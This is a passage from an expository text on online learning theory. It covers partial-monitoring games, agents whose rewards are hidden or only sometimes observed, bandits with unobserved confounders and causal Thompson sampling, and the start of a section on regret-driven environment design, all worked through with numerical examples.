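| Easy | A call costs more than 0 and at most 1/2 | √T | 1,000 |
| Hard | A call costs more than 1/2 | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | The program cannot call | T | 1,000,000 |

If calls are free, the program calls every time and loses nothing. No other action could have done better, so its regret is zero.

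Now suppose a call costs 1/4. The best single action is to mark everything as legitimate if fewer than a quarter of the emails are spam, and to mark everything as spam if more than three quarters are. In between, calling every time is best, because it loses 1/4 per email and either label loses more. The program's close decisions are therefore always between a label and a call, never between the two labels, and a call reveals the answer.

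Suppose that marking emails as legitimate beats calling by a small margin Δ per email. The program needs about 1/Δ² calls to detect the margin, and each call adds Δ to its regret, so detecting the margin adds about 1/Δ in total. If the program never detects it, its regret over T emails is at most ΔT. The worst margin is the one at which these two amounts are equal. With a million emails, that margin is 1/1,000 and each amount is 1,000.

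If a call carries a loss of 1, the same as a wrong label, calling is never the best action. When about half the emails are spam, the program's close decision is now between the two labels. It can compare them only by calling, and each call adds about 1/2 more loss than a guess, however small the margin between the labels. Finding the better label therefore adds a loss of about 1/Δ² instead of 1/Δ. When Δ is 1/100, this equals ΔT, and both are 10,000. Antos and colleagues use this version, in which the program has to take a loss to see a label, as their example of a hard game.

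If the program cannot call at all, it never finds out whether its guesses are right. Suppose either every email is spam or every email is legitimate. Then, as in the problem of the two doors, regret is at least T/2 in one of the two cases, even if the program changes its guess from one email to the next.

### Local and global observability

The general test is based on pairs of actions called *neighbours*. Two actions are neighbours if a slight change in the mix of outcomes can switch the best action from one to the other. A game is *globally observable* if the agent can estimate the difference in loss between any two neighbours using feedback from all its actions. It is *locally observable* if the agent can do so using feedback from only those two actions and any others that are just as good whenever the two tie. Local observability makes a game easy because the agent can learn to choose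 between neighbours without taking an action that is clearly worse. A game that is only globally observable is hard, and one that is neither is hopeless, unless a single action is always best.

The agent needs to estimate only the differences between losses. In the version with expensive calls, if an email is spam, marking it as spam loses 1 less than marking it as legitimate. If the email is legitimate, marking it as spam loses 1 more. If the program calls at random in about 1% of rounds, it can record a difference of −100 when a call reveals spam, +100 when a call reveals a legitimate email, and 0 in every round without a call. On average, these records match the true differences. This is importance weighting again, except that the feedback from one action is used to compare two others whose losses the program never sees.

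Hidden payoffs do not always slow learning. Antos and colleagues give the example of a grower who can either taste or sell each apple. Selling a rotten apple loses 1, and so does tasting a healthy one, because it can no longer be sold. The grower never finds out whether a sold apple was rotten. The game is still easy, with regret growing as √T, as in an ordinary bandit problem, because there are only two actions and one of them, tasting, reveals whether the apple is rotten.

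### Why these games need other algorithms

Optimism and Thompson sampling both take an action because it might be the best one. With calls at a price of 1, a call is never the best action whatever the share of spam, so neither method would ever make one. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023), in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*, note that these methods therefore cannot guarantee sublinear regret in every partial monitoring game. They recommend *information-directed sampling*, which chooses the agent's probabilities to make

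(expected regret)² / (expected information gained)

as small as possible. For example, suppose the program estimates a regret of 0.1 for guessing and 0.6 for calling, and only a call provides information, which counts as 1 unit. If it calls with probability q, the ratio is (0.1 + 0.5q)²/q, which is smallest when q is 0.2. Once the estimates have fallen to 0.01 and 0.51, the best q is 0.02. The program calls less often as guessing becomes safer, but it doesn't stop while it still has something to learn. Kirschner and colleagues prove that the method comes close to the best possible growth rate in every game with finitely many actions, provided the outcomes come from a fixed distribution.

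The algorithm in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) handles an adversary by starting from Hedge and adjusting its probabilities before each round. Suppose a call incurs a loss of 1/4, and Hedge proposes each of the two labels with probability 0.3 and a call with probability 0.4. The labels together contribute 0.3 to the expected loss, whether or not the email is spam. Moving their combined probability of 0.6 to calling reduces that contribution to 0.15 and guarantees that the program learns the label. The algorithm looks for such improvements by solving an optimisation problem in every round, and the same procedure gives near-optimal results for bandit problems and hard games.

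All these results assume that the agent knows the two tables. This is reasonable for spam filtering, where a wrong label is plainly worse than a right one, but a program that writes reports may not know what the supervisor would think of each draft. The tables can also become too large to manage. Kirschner and colleagues point out that an ordinary bandit problem with success-or-failure payoffs needs a column for every combination of results, so 20 actions would require about a million columns. Their version replaces the tables with a smaller set of numerical features.

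### An agent that grades itself

If nobody marks a program's guesses, only someone who knows the right answers can calculate its regret. The program might fill in each missing score with its own best estimate, but Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, shows that this can make its regret disappear without improving its behaviour.

In a simple form of Kosoy's example, a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. In each round the agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a reward of 1 if its choice matches the bit, and 0 otherwise. It always observes the same thing, so it learns nothing about the bit. For instance, the bit could represent whether the supervisor, who left without saying, wanted the program to file a set of documents by date or by sender.

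Every policy earns an expected 1/2 per round. An agent that knew the bit would earn 1, so Bayesian regret is 1/2 per round. If we replace each reward with its expected value given what the agent has seen, either choice earns 1/2, because the agent has learned nothing. The table shows expected totals over 100 rounds.

| | True reward | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any policy of the agent | 50 | 50 |
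| An agent that knows the bit | 100 | 50 |
| Bayesian regret | 50 | 0 |

The replacement does not affect the agent's own expected payoff, because its choices cannot depend on a bit it knows nothing about. The benchmark's choices do depend on the bit. With the true reward, the informed agent picks the better action for each value of the bit, and then we average:

average over b of [max over a of r(a, b)] = 1,

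where r(a, b) is the reward for choosing a when the bit is b. Replacing the reward reverses the order, so that the averaging comes first:

max over a of [average over b of r(a, b)] = 1/2.

The informed agent still knows the bit, but it no longer benefits, because the new reward treats both choices alike.

An agent that grades itself in this way can therefore report zero regret while earning half the possible reward. It did as well as anyone with its beliefs could have done, but its regret figure excludes the reward it lost by not knowing the bit. Measuring the loss from ignorance is the main reason for using Bayesian regret. To measure that loss, a designer has to calculate regret from the true rewards, or from scores that do not come from the agent's own estimates.

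The gap is much smaller if the agent can learn the bit. Suppose that calling the supervisor reveals the bit but takes one round, in which the agent earns nothing. An agent that calls at once earns 99 over 100 rounds, so its true regret is 1. It also earns 99 under the expected reward, but its regret by that measure is 0, because even an informed agent would have to call the supervisor to raise the expected reward above 1/2. An agent that never called would have a regret of 49 under the expected reward and a true regret of 50, so self-grading would still show that never calling was a mistake.

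### Rewards defined by experiments

Kosoy's remedy is to allow only rewards that some experiment could measure. Two situations count as the same if the agent would see the same things, with the same probabilities, whatever it did from then on. The reward has to meet three conditions:

- Situations that count as the same have the same reward.
- The reward of a random mixture of two situations is the average of their rewards, weighted by their probabilities.
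- The reward depends less and less on observations further in the future.

The hidden bit violates the first condition because the agent would see the same things whatever the bit's value. Kosoy proves that a reward function meets all three conditions if and only if some experiment measures it. An experiment here is a rule for acting that eventually stops, together with a score for what the agent saw. It measures the reward function if its average score equals the reward of the situation in which it began.

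The agent does not have to run the experiment every time. For the email program, the reward for today's work could be the score the supervisor would give if the program called now, whether or not it does call. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly but does not know which metal is heavier until it weighs some. It can then sort the rest by colour.

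Some experiments destroy what they measure. Kosoy imagines an agent that pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter shows the agent what it has made but also sets the machinery moving at random, which ruins the paperclips. The agent should open the shutter occasionally to learn which lever movements work and keep it closed the rest of the time, so it never sees most of the paperclips it is rewarded for.

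Kosoy also proves a regret bound for agents with such rewards. The algorithm is a form of Thompson sampling that runs the experiment between periods of normal work. If the agent plans for about H rounds, total regret grows roughly like H^(2/3), compared with √H when the agent sees its rewards. Hard games also have the H^(2/3) rate, probably for a similar reason, since the agent does not work on the task while it experiments. The bound also increases with the length of the experiment and with the variety of reward functions the agent considers possible. It assumes there are no traps.

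The remedy excludes some goals that people may have. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses a bodyguard robot that could save someone's life by blocking a bullet and being destroyed. After its destruction the robot observes nothing, whether or not the person survived, so both outcomes must have the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the one in which the person lives. One alternative is to give up learning guarantees and only require the agent to maximise expected payoff under its prior. Another is to let an advisor take the irreversible decisions, as in Kosoy's work on delegation, but Kosoy leaves the proof for this case to future work.

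### Monitored decision processes

A *monitored Markov decision process* adds a second process, the *monitor*, to an ordinary Markov decision process. The monitor has its own states, such as "supervisor in the room" and "supervisor away", and the agent may have actions that change them, such as calling the supervisor. The agent may also receive a penalty for being watched. After each action, the agent sees either the true reward or a blank. Its goal is to maximise the total of all rewards, including those it does not see, minus any penalties.

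In partial monitoring, the agent knows the loss table, whereas here it has to learn the rewards. An action can also affect what the agent sees much later. For example, calling the supervisor may restore the scores for a whole afternoon.

*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) distinguishes between *solvable* and *unsolvable* problems. A problem is solvable if some policy is the best one under every reward function that the agent cannot rule out, however much it explores. This holds if the supervisor eventually scores every kind of work. If the supervisor never scores evening work, the problem may be unsolvable. In the extreme case, which the paper calls *hopeless*, every policy is the best one under some reward function that the agent cannot rule out. This happens if the supervisor never scores any work.

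The usual ways of handling missing data do badly even in a solvable problem. Mohammedalamen and Bowling simulated a robot that waters plants in a room. It earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. It sees these rewards only if it asks someone to watch, which lowers its reward by 0.2 per step.

- A robot that treated every blank as a zero asked for someone to watch all the time. To this robot, watering a dry plant seemed to earn 0.8 with someone watching and nothing otherwise.
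- A robot that ignored the steps with blanks learned to ask whenever it watered a plant.
- A robot that predicted the missing rewards from those it had seen soon stopped asking. It earned the most.

The third robot grades itself, but its estimates come from real scores for similar work, so they can be accurate.

### Why optimism fails

Optimistic agents usually correct their own mistakes because they see the low rewards. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor in which this fails. A small coin lies at the left end and a large one at the right end, and the agent starts next to the small coin. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which reduces its reward. Pushing the button plays the same role as calling the supervisor.

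Suppose the small coin is worth 1, the large one is worth 5, and the agent starts with an optimistic estimate of 10 for each. If it could see its rewards, it would take the small coin, lower that estimate to 1 and try the large one. If it doesn't push the button, it can't see what the small coin was worth, so both estimates stay at 10. The small coin is closer, so the agent keeps taking it forever. It never sees a reason to push the button, because it already expects 10 and pushing would only reduce its reward.

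Thompson sampling has the same problem. In every environment the agent considers possible, the best plan is to go straight to a coin, so the agent never pushes the button, whichever environment it samples.

Parisi and colleagues therefore separate exploration from reward-seeking. Their agent counts how often it has tried each action in each situation, where the situation includes the monitor's state. If the least-tried combination has been tried N times after t steps and (ln t)/N is above a fixed threshold, the agent goes and tries it, regardless of the reward it expects there. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent tries every combination about 138 times in the first million steps and about 46 more times in the next 99 million. It pushes the button often enough to learn what the coins are worth, then mostly collects the large coin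 without pushing it. The proof that this works assumes that the agent can reach every combination and can see every reward under some circumstances.

### Pessimism about rewards that stay hidden

An agent cannot learn the value of a permanently hidden reward by exploring. Kazemipour and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds gold if it goes up, a snake if it goes right, and something it will never see if it goes left. The unseen object may be a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold. They propose that the agent assume the lowest possible value for every reward it can never observe, so it takes the gold. They call the resulting policy "minimax-optimal", although it follows maximin rather than minimax regret.

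Maximin and minimax regret can disagree here. Suppose the gold is worth 1, the treasure 5 and the snake −10. The largest possible regret is 4 for taking the gold and 11 for going left, so minimax regret takes the gold, as maximin does. If the snake is worth −1 instead, the largest regret of going left falls to 2. Minimax regret now goes left, while maximin still takes the gold. Maximin, the pessimistic rule, gives the best guaranteed payoff, but whether it is the best policy depends on whether that guarantee is what matters. It makes most sense when the agent could lose far more from a hidden mistake than it could gain from a hidden success.

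Pessimism also has to come at the right time. An agent that assumed the worst about every reward it had not yet seen would avoid those actions and never find out which rewards it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues deal with this in an algorithm called *Monitored MBIE-EB*, which alternates between two kinds of episode:

1. In an "observe" episode, the agent ignores its normal rewards and tries to see rewards it has never seen. The more often it has failed at a particular attempt, the less it values trying again.
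2. In an "optimise" episode, it tries to earn as much as possible. It is optimistic about rewards it has seen only a few times and pessimistic about those it has never seen.

For the first kind of episode, the agent uses an upper estimate of the chance that another attempt will reveal the reward. After n failures, the estimate is 1 − e^(−β/n), where β sets how persistent the agent is. If β is 5, the estimate is 39% after 10 failures, 5% after 100 and 0.5% after 1,000. So a program whose evening calls are never answered would gradually stop making them. In the experiments, the number of "observe" episodes grew only with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent spent nearly all its time on the task.

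Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound on how long such learning takes. With high probability, the agent's policy is within ε of the minimax-optimal one in all but a limited number of steps. The limit is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest chance of seeing a reward, among the rewards the agent can ever see. If the supervisor answers only one call in 20, the limit is 20 times as high as if every call got an answer. Kazemipour and colleagues also show that no algorithm can avoid this kind of dependence on ρ. The bound is far too large to use in planning, because it also contains the factors 1/ε³ and 1/(1 − γ)⁵, where γ is the weight on the next step's reward relative to the present one. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, these two factors multiply to 10^13.

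The algorithm learns much faster in practice. In one test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a treasure with a reward of 1, while avoiding a snake with a penalty of 10 and several cells whose rewards it could never see. It could turn on a monitor to see other rewards, at a penalty of 0.2 per step. The new algorithm learned to avoid the cells with hidden rewards, even when the monitor worked only 5% of the time, whereas the earlier algorithm of Parisi and colleagues kept entering them. Across 48 test environments, the new algorithm did better in 43 and about equally well in the other five. When it was given a model of the monitor in advance, it needed 30% fewer steps in the grid where the monitor worked 5% of the time.

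The grid favours pessimism because every hidden cell carried a penalty of 10. If one of those cells had held a treasure, the same policy would have looked overcautious. Kazemipour and colleagues also note that the earlier algorithm would learn to avoid hidden cells if it started with pessimistic estimates instead of random ones, so its starting estimates partly explain its failure in this test. Both algorithms keep a separate count for every situation, which restricts them to small environments.

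### From the watched half of a room to the other half

An agent that can recognise similarities between situations does not always need to assume the worst. In another of Mohammedalamen and Bowling's experiments, the watering robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable because the robot cannot rule out that watering plants on the right is harmful. A neural network trained on the rewards from the left half predicted similar rewards for the right half, and the robot watered plants about equally well in both. A pessimistic robot that treated each location separately would have left the plants on the right unwatered.

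The same ability led to mistakes when Mohammedalamen and Bowling placed cacti only in the right half. Watering a cactus carried a penalty of 1, which the robot never saw. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, although its input showed that they were different.

They then put cacti in both halves, so that the robot could learn to leave them alone, and added unfamiliar plants on the right. To make the robot cautious, they trained 500 networks to predict rewards and had the robot plan for the worst few of 10 random draws, using the method from *Learning to Be Cautious*. The standard robot watered one kind of unfamiliar plant about four times per episode, roughly as often as the ordinary plants nearby. This kind's input code was the exact opposite of a cactus's, which may be why the network predicted such a high reward for it. The cautious robots watered it about a fifth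 as often and watered ordinary plants slightly more. Planning for the worst draw gave almost the same result as planning for the worst five.

These figures are uncertain, since the 95% interval for the standard robot's four waterings runs from 0.8 to 8. They also measure caution rather than success. Watering the unfamiliar plant less is an improvement if it is like a cactus, but if it needs water, the cautious robot lets it dry out. More practice in that half of the room would not correct the mistake, because the robot never receives any rewards from there.

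## When a hidden cause shapes both inclination and outcome

The watering robot could not see some of its rewards, but even an agent that sees every reward can misread them if an unobserved factor influences both what it is inclined to do and how well that turns out. Statisticians call such a factor a *confounder*.

Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, give a medical example in which the confounder is the patient's age. Doctors give treatment A to the oldest 20% of patients and treatment B to everyone else. The youngest 40% of all patients would recover on A, but only the youngest 30% would recover on B. B looks better in the records, because 37.5% of the patients who took it recovered and none of those who took A did. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone took A, and only 30% if everyone took B.

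Medical trials avoid this mistake by assigning treatments at random, since a coin toss does not depend on the patient's age. But random assignment also discards what the doctor's own choice would have revealed about the patient. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl showed in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015) that an agent that ignores this information can keep losing payoff no matter how long it learns.

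### The greedy casino

Their example is a casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. Which one a gambler wants to play depends on whether they are drunk and whether the lights are blinking. Gamblers don't notice this influence, but the casino has studied it. Its machines detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning. The four combinations of drunkenness and blinking lights, shown below, are equally likely.

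| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Steady | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Steady | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row, the gambler prefers the worse machine. The average chance of winning therefore depends on how the gambler chooses:

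- Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, or 15% on average.
- Gamblers who play a machine picked at random win 30% of the time. The four numbers in each machine's column average 0.30.
- Gamblers who go against their inclination win 50% of the time when sober and 40% when drunk, or 45% on average.

The law in this example requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors recruit gamblers, assign them to machines at random and find that both machines pay exactly 30%. The casino passes the test, although its ordinary customers win half as often as the recruits.

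### Why standard algorithms see two equal machines

UCB, Thompson sampling and Exp3 choose a machine using past payoffs and, in some cases, random numbers. Neither is related to whether the present gambler is drunk or the lights are blinking. Each machine's record therefore mixes all four rows and settles at 30%, as it did for the inspectors, and more data only confirm that the machines are tied.

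Whether this counts as failure depends on the benchmark. The algorithms have no pseudo-regret compared with always playing the best single machine, since both machines pay the same on average. But Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl compare them with a player who knows the hidden conditions and always picks the better machine. That player wins 45% of the time, so the algorithms' regret grows by 0.15 per round, or 150 over 1,000 rounds.

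Here the agent can match a player with much more information, because the gambler's inclination reveals everything the agent needs to know about the hidden conditions. It would usually be unfair to expect this of an agent.

### Three payoffs for the same machine

Let X be the machine the gambler is inclined to play, and let Y be 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The payoff of M1 can mean three things:

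- The payoff given an *observed* choice, E[Y | X = M1], is how often gamblers win when they choose M1 themselves. It is 0.15.
- The payoff given an *imposed* choice, E[Y | do(X = M1)], is how often they win when someone else sends them to M1. It is 0.30.
- The payoff of M1 for a gambler inclined towards M2, E[Y_M1 | X = M2], is 0.45.

The last of these is a *counterfactual* quantity because it concerns how people would fare if they acted against their inclination. If a gambler is inclined towards M1 and plays it, the payoff is the same as for an observed choice of M1.

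An imposed choice averages over gamblers with different inclinations. In symbols, the payoff of imposing action a is

E[Y | do(X = a)] = Σ over x of P(X = x) E[Y_a | X = x].

For M1, this gives 0.30 = ½ × 0.15 + ½ × E[Y_M1 | X = M2], so the unknown payoff is 0.45. Someone with both the inspectors' results and a record of ordinary play could discover the winning strategy without testing it. The calculation does not work with three machines, because the imposed payoff of M1 would then include the unknown payoffs of two groups of gamblers who prefer other machines, and one equation cannot determine both.

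### The regret decision criterion

The *regret decision criterion* tells an agent inclined towards x to choose the action a with the highest

E[Y_a | X = x].

In the casino, this means always switching machines. Under the criterion, the agent maximises expected payoff, using its own inclination as evidence about the hidden factor. The name refers to the question of whether the agent would have done better by going against its intuition. The criterion contains no regret term and has little to do with minimax regret or regret aversion.

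In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) call the same rule the *counterfactual decision criterion*. They prove that the best policy under this criterion is never worse than the best imposed choice, because an agent can always ignore its inclination.

An agent can learn the necessary payoffs by *intention-specific randomisation*:

1. Stop just before acting and note the intended action.
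2. Choose the actual action at random.
3. Record the payoff under the pair of intended and actual actions.
4. After enough rounds, look up the intended action and take whichever actual action has the highest average payoff for it.

Over 400 rounds in the casino, each of the four pairs would come up about 100 times. The agent would win about 15 times in each pair where it played the machine it intended to play, and about 45 times in each of the others. An ordinary randomised trial would produce the same wins but record only the machine played, so both machines would show about 60 wins in 200 plays.

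The agent can learn without a separate trial period. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee also run one copy of UCB for each intended action. With K actions and T rounds, the regret bound grows like K√(T ln T), whereas the usual worst-case bound for UCB grows like √(KT ln T). Tracking intentions therefore multiplies the bound by about √K, or roughly 3 with ten actions, even if the intentions turn out to carry no information about outcomes.

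### Testing causal Thompson sampling

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl built the criterion into Thompson sampling. Their algorithm, *causal Thompson sampling*, starts with a record of ordinary play, which shows how well gamblers do when they follow their inclination, so it mainly has to learn what happens when they don't. In each round it records which machine the gambler intends to play and applies Thompson sampling to its estimates for gamblers with that intention. To speed up learning, it also lowers the success rate drawn for the machine that currently looks worse. If the estimated success rates differ by 0.30, it reduces that draw by 30%.

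They tested it in the greedy casino and in a second casino where observational and experimental data favour different machines. Gamblers in the second casino win 40% of the time when they choose M1 and 15% when they choose M2. With random assignment, M2 wins 37.5% of the time and M1 35%. Yet every gambler should switch away from the machine they are inclined to choose, because those inclined towards M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and those inclined towards M2 would win 30% on M1. The table shows average regret over 1,000 rounds, measured against a player who knew the hidden conditions.

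| Algorithm | Greedy casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| Thompson sampling that also sees the intention | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from using the intention at all. The remaining difference between the last two algorithms is harder to interpret, because only causal Thompson sampling used the record of ordinary play. In the reviews that the machine learning conference NIPS published alongside *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, one reviewer asked why the other algorithm did not get the same data. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the extra data and how much from the adjusted draws.

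### How much an inclination reveals

In the greedy casino, a gambler's inclination is as useful as full knowledge because it identifies the best machine in all four conditions: M2 if the gambler prefers M1, and M1 if the gambler prefers M2. Changing only the last row of the payout table, for drunk gamblers and blinking lights, can break this pattern.

| Payouts in the last row (M1, M2) | Best single machine | Regret decision criterion | Player who knows the hidden conditions |
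|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.40 (original) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.40, 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.60, 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

With payouts of 0.40 and 0.20, gamblers inclined towards M1 should still switch, since M2 wins 35% of the time for them and M1 only 25%. But switching is now a mistake for the drunk ones, and an agent cannot tell from inclination alone which gamblers are drunk. The criterion halves the regret of always playing the best single machine, from 0.10 to 0.05 per round, but further learning cannot reduce it any more.

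With payouts of 0.60 and 0.00, M1 is the better machine for both groups, so the criterion always chooses it and gains nothing over the best single machine. The inclination still predicts how often a gambler will win, but it no longer affects which machine to play. Likewise, in Park and Lee's medical example, the doctor's choice strongly predicts a patient's chance of recovery, but no patient does better on B than on A.

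Skalnes (2022) states in *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* that observing the natural choice has no value whenever that choice is independent of the reward under the agent's policy. The converse is false, because the observation can be useless even when the choice and reward are related.

An inclination can also be worth following. In *Structural Causal Bandits*, Lee and Bareinboim describe a system in which a hidden coin toss determines both a variable's natural setting and which setting gives a reward of 1. Left alone, the variable always takes the rewarded setting. If an agent fixes it at either value, the reward is 1 only half the time. The best action is to leave the variable alone, but an algorithm that can only choose between the two fixed settings will never find it.

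### Is the intention just another piece of context?

In a *contextual bandit* problem, the agent sees some relevant information, such as a patient's age, before each choice. A NIPS reviewer objected that if an agent can measure its intention before acting, the casino is "just" a contextual bandit. In their reply, Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl largely agreed that a contextual algorithm can solve the problem by treating the intention as context. They argued that their contribution was to separate the intended action from the executed one, which also lets an agent use records of ordinary behaviour.

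This seems a fair division of credit, since the learning method is mostly familiar and the new idea is to keep information that randomisation normally discards. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee add that an intention differs in practice from ordinary context. A patient's age stays the same whoever makes the decision, but a doctor's intention exists only if the doctor considers the case, so a hospital that replaced the doctor with a program would lose that information.

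### Who or what has the inclination?

The same reviewer thought it was a strong assumption that anyone can measure an intention before the action. The authors replied that one can interrupt any reasoning agent just before it acts and treat the choice it was about to make as its intention. People may change their minds several times while deliberating, but Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only the final choice as the intention.

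That answer creates a difficulty once the agent knows the rule. Suppose a gambler feels drawn to M1, remembers that switching improves her odds, and decides to play M2. If she then treats M2 as her inclination and switches again, she ends up on M1 and wins 15% of the time. The inclination has to come from the same process that produced the data, before the agent applies what it has learned.

The assumption is harder to satisfy for an artificial agent. The action that UCB proposes depends only on past results, so an agent would learn nothing new about the present gambler from it. A useful proposal would have to come from a process that uses information the final decision rule does not have.

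In the applied examples, the inclination usually belongs to a person. Skalnes imagines a driver who turns the wheel and a computer that senses the turn and makes the final decision about where the car goes. The computer can learn when to overrule the driver if it senses the driver's choice accurately and road conditions don't change before it acts. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee mention drone footage of motorways that doesn't show the tail lights of the car in front. A driver who sees those lights may start to brake, so knowing the driver's intention could help a program that relies on the footage.

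A program that performs better by using a person's intentions is less autonomous, because that person must keep forming them. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee study a simulated shop in which a program decides whether to reorder stock. Doing what the manager intends earns 0.1 per step on average, and doing the opposite earns 0.9. A program allowed to consult the manager in 10% of steps did only slightly better than a fully automatic one, while a program allowed to consult in 90% of steps came close to one that always consulted.

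They conclude that human intuition should stay "in the loop" as long as it has access to information about the task. This is true only if the program lacks that information. In the casino, a program with a sensor that detected drunkenness and blinking lights would not need to know the gambler's inclination.

### When nobody may override the choice

Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, point out that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. In those cases, an agent cannot collect the data that the regret decision criterion requires. They consider a program that recommends a treatment and then records which treatment the patient took. This record reveals something about the patient's inclination, but too late to change the recommendation to that patient. The program can use it only when attributing the result to a treatment.

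A program can go badly wrong if it credits the treatment that the patient actually took, although doing so seems natural. Suppose half the patients are rich and healthy and always take a drug, while the other half are poor and less healthy and take it only when the program advises it. The drug lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25. Rich patients score 0.75 with it, and poor patients score −0.25 with it and 0 without it.

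- If the program credits the treatment taken, the drug averages at least 0.25 and going without it averages 0. The program keeps recommending a harmful drug, and its regret grows in proportion to the number of patients.
- If the program credits its own recommendation, recommending the drug averages 0.25 and advising against it averages 0.375. The program learns to advise against it.

Crediting the recommendation keeps the usual regret guarantees, but learning can be slow if many patients ignore the advice. Della Penna and colleagues therefore run three versions of a bandit algorithm that assign credit differently, and use Exp3 to choose among them. In simulations based on data from a stroke trial, their best method saved 9.2 more lives than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. The gain is modest, and the method cannot learn the inclination before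 acting, as the winning gamblers do.

### A casino that changes its payouts

The criterion also assumes that the relation between inclination and payoff stays the same. The greedy casino set its payouts to exploit the gamblers' habits, so it would have an incentive to change them if the gamblers started switching. By swapping the two payouts in every row, it could reduce the switchers' chance of winning from 45% to 15%. An agent that kept learning would eventually go back to following its inclination, and the casino could then swap the payouts again.

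Tossing a coin protects the gambler from this. The two payouts in each row add up to 0.60, so a coin toss wins 30% of the time, however often the casino swaps them. Running Exp3 separately for each inclination would not guarantee more than 30%, because if the casino used each arrangement half the time, every fixed response would also win only 30% of the time. The gambler can win the extra 15 percentage points only while the casino doesn't react.

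### Several decisions in a row

Overriding one decision can change what the person wants to do next. In Skalnes's longer example, the driver first sets the turn signal and then turns the wheel. If the computer changes the signal from left to right, the driver's next inclination responds to the changed signal and may differ from what it would have been if the computer had left the signal alone.

The computer can still estimate how well a policy works by recording the first inclination, the first action, the next inclination, the second action and the reward. Skalnes leaves open how to use these records to answer the purely counterfactual question of how the drive would have gone if a driver who would naturally have chosen left both times had taken a different action each time.

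Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee treat the current situation and the intended action as one enlarged situation. The problem then becomes an ordinary Markov decision process, and an adapted standard algorithm has regret that grows roughly as √T over T episodes. In some environments, the regret of any algorithm that ignores intentions grows in proportion to T.

This works on the assumption that the environment draws the hidden factors afresh at every step. If a gambler stayed drunk all evening, earlier choices would also be evidence about the gambler's current state, so the latest intention alone would no longer be enough.

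Park and Lee consider another way to go beyond ordinary interventions. In their example, a patient's health report goes to a doctor and an AI tool, whose assessments both affect treatment. A special interface could send the doctor a report of the patient's current health and the tool a report of the health the patient might have after taking up regular exercise. Both assessments must concern the same patient, because combining results from two patients would mix up their hidden characteristics. Park and Lee warn that a counterfactual may be well defined even though no available experiment can produce it.

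Actions of this kind give an agent more options to explore, but knowing which variables influence which others can rule some of them out. For ordinary interventions in a simulated system of ten variables, Park and Lee's method reduced 19,683 options to 54 while keeping the best one. Thompson sampling's average regret over 50,000 rounds fell from about 4,930 to 31. The agent was given only part of the causal structure, but that part was correct, which is hard to guarantee when some causes are hidden.

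## Regret as a training objective

The designer of an AI agent can look for the agent's weaknesses in order to train it where it does worst. In *environment design*, a program called the adversary proposes the training situations in which the agent's return, its total payoff from one attempt, falls furthest short of the best possible return. The agent then trains on those situations.

### How environment design works

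Suppose an agent is learning to find its way through mazes. A generator can place the walls, the starting point and the goal in many ways, and researchers call each arrangement a *level*. The simplest method, *domain randomisation*, trains the agent on levels drawn at random, but many of these may have nothing to teach it. Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed a game in 2020 that chooses levels more deliberately:

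1. The adversary proposes levels.
2. The agent plays them.
3. The agent adjusts its policy to earn more, and the adversary adjusts its proposals to find levels with more regret.

If neither side can improve any further, the agent has the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, as Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain. This is minimax regret with levels as the states and policies as the acts. Let V(π, θ) be the expected return of policy π on level θ, and V*(θ) the best expected return on that level. The objective, *minimax expected regret*, is

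min over π of max over θ of [V*(θ) − V(π, θ)].

*COvolve* (2026) describes a simple design in which the adversary instead chooses the level with the lowest return. The table shows why many researchers prefer regret.

| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Winding maze | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Maze with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

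An adversary trained to minimise the agent's return will pick a maze whose goal is walled off, where the agent can learn nothing. If it is trained to maximise regret instead, it will pick a winding maze that the agent could solve but has not yet mastered. Once the agent masters that maze, its regret there disappears and the adversary moves on, so the mazes tend to become harder as the agent improves.

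### A mouse that goes to the corner

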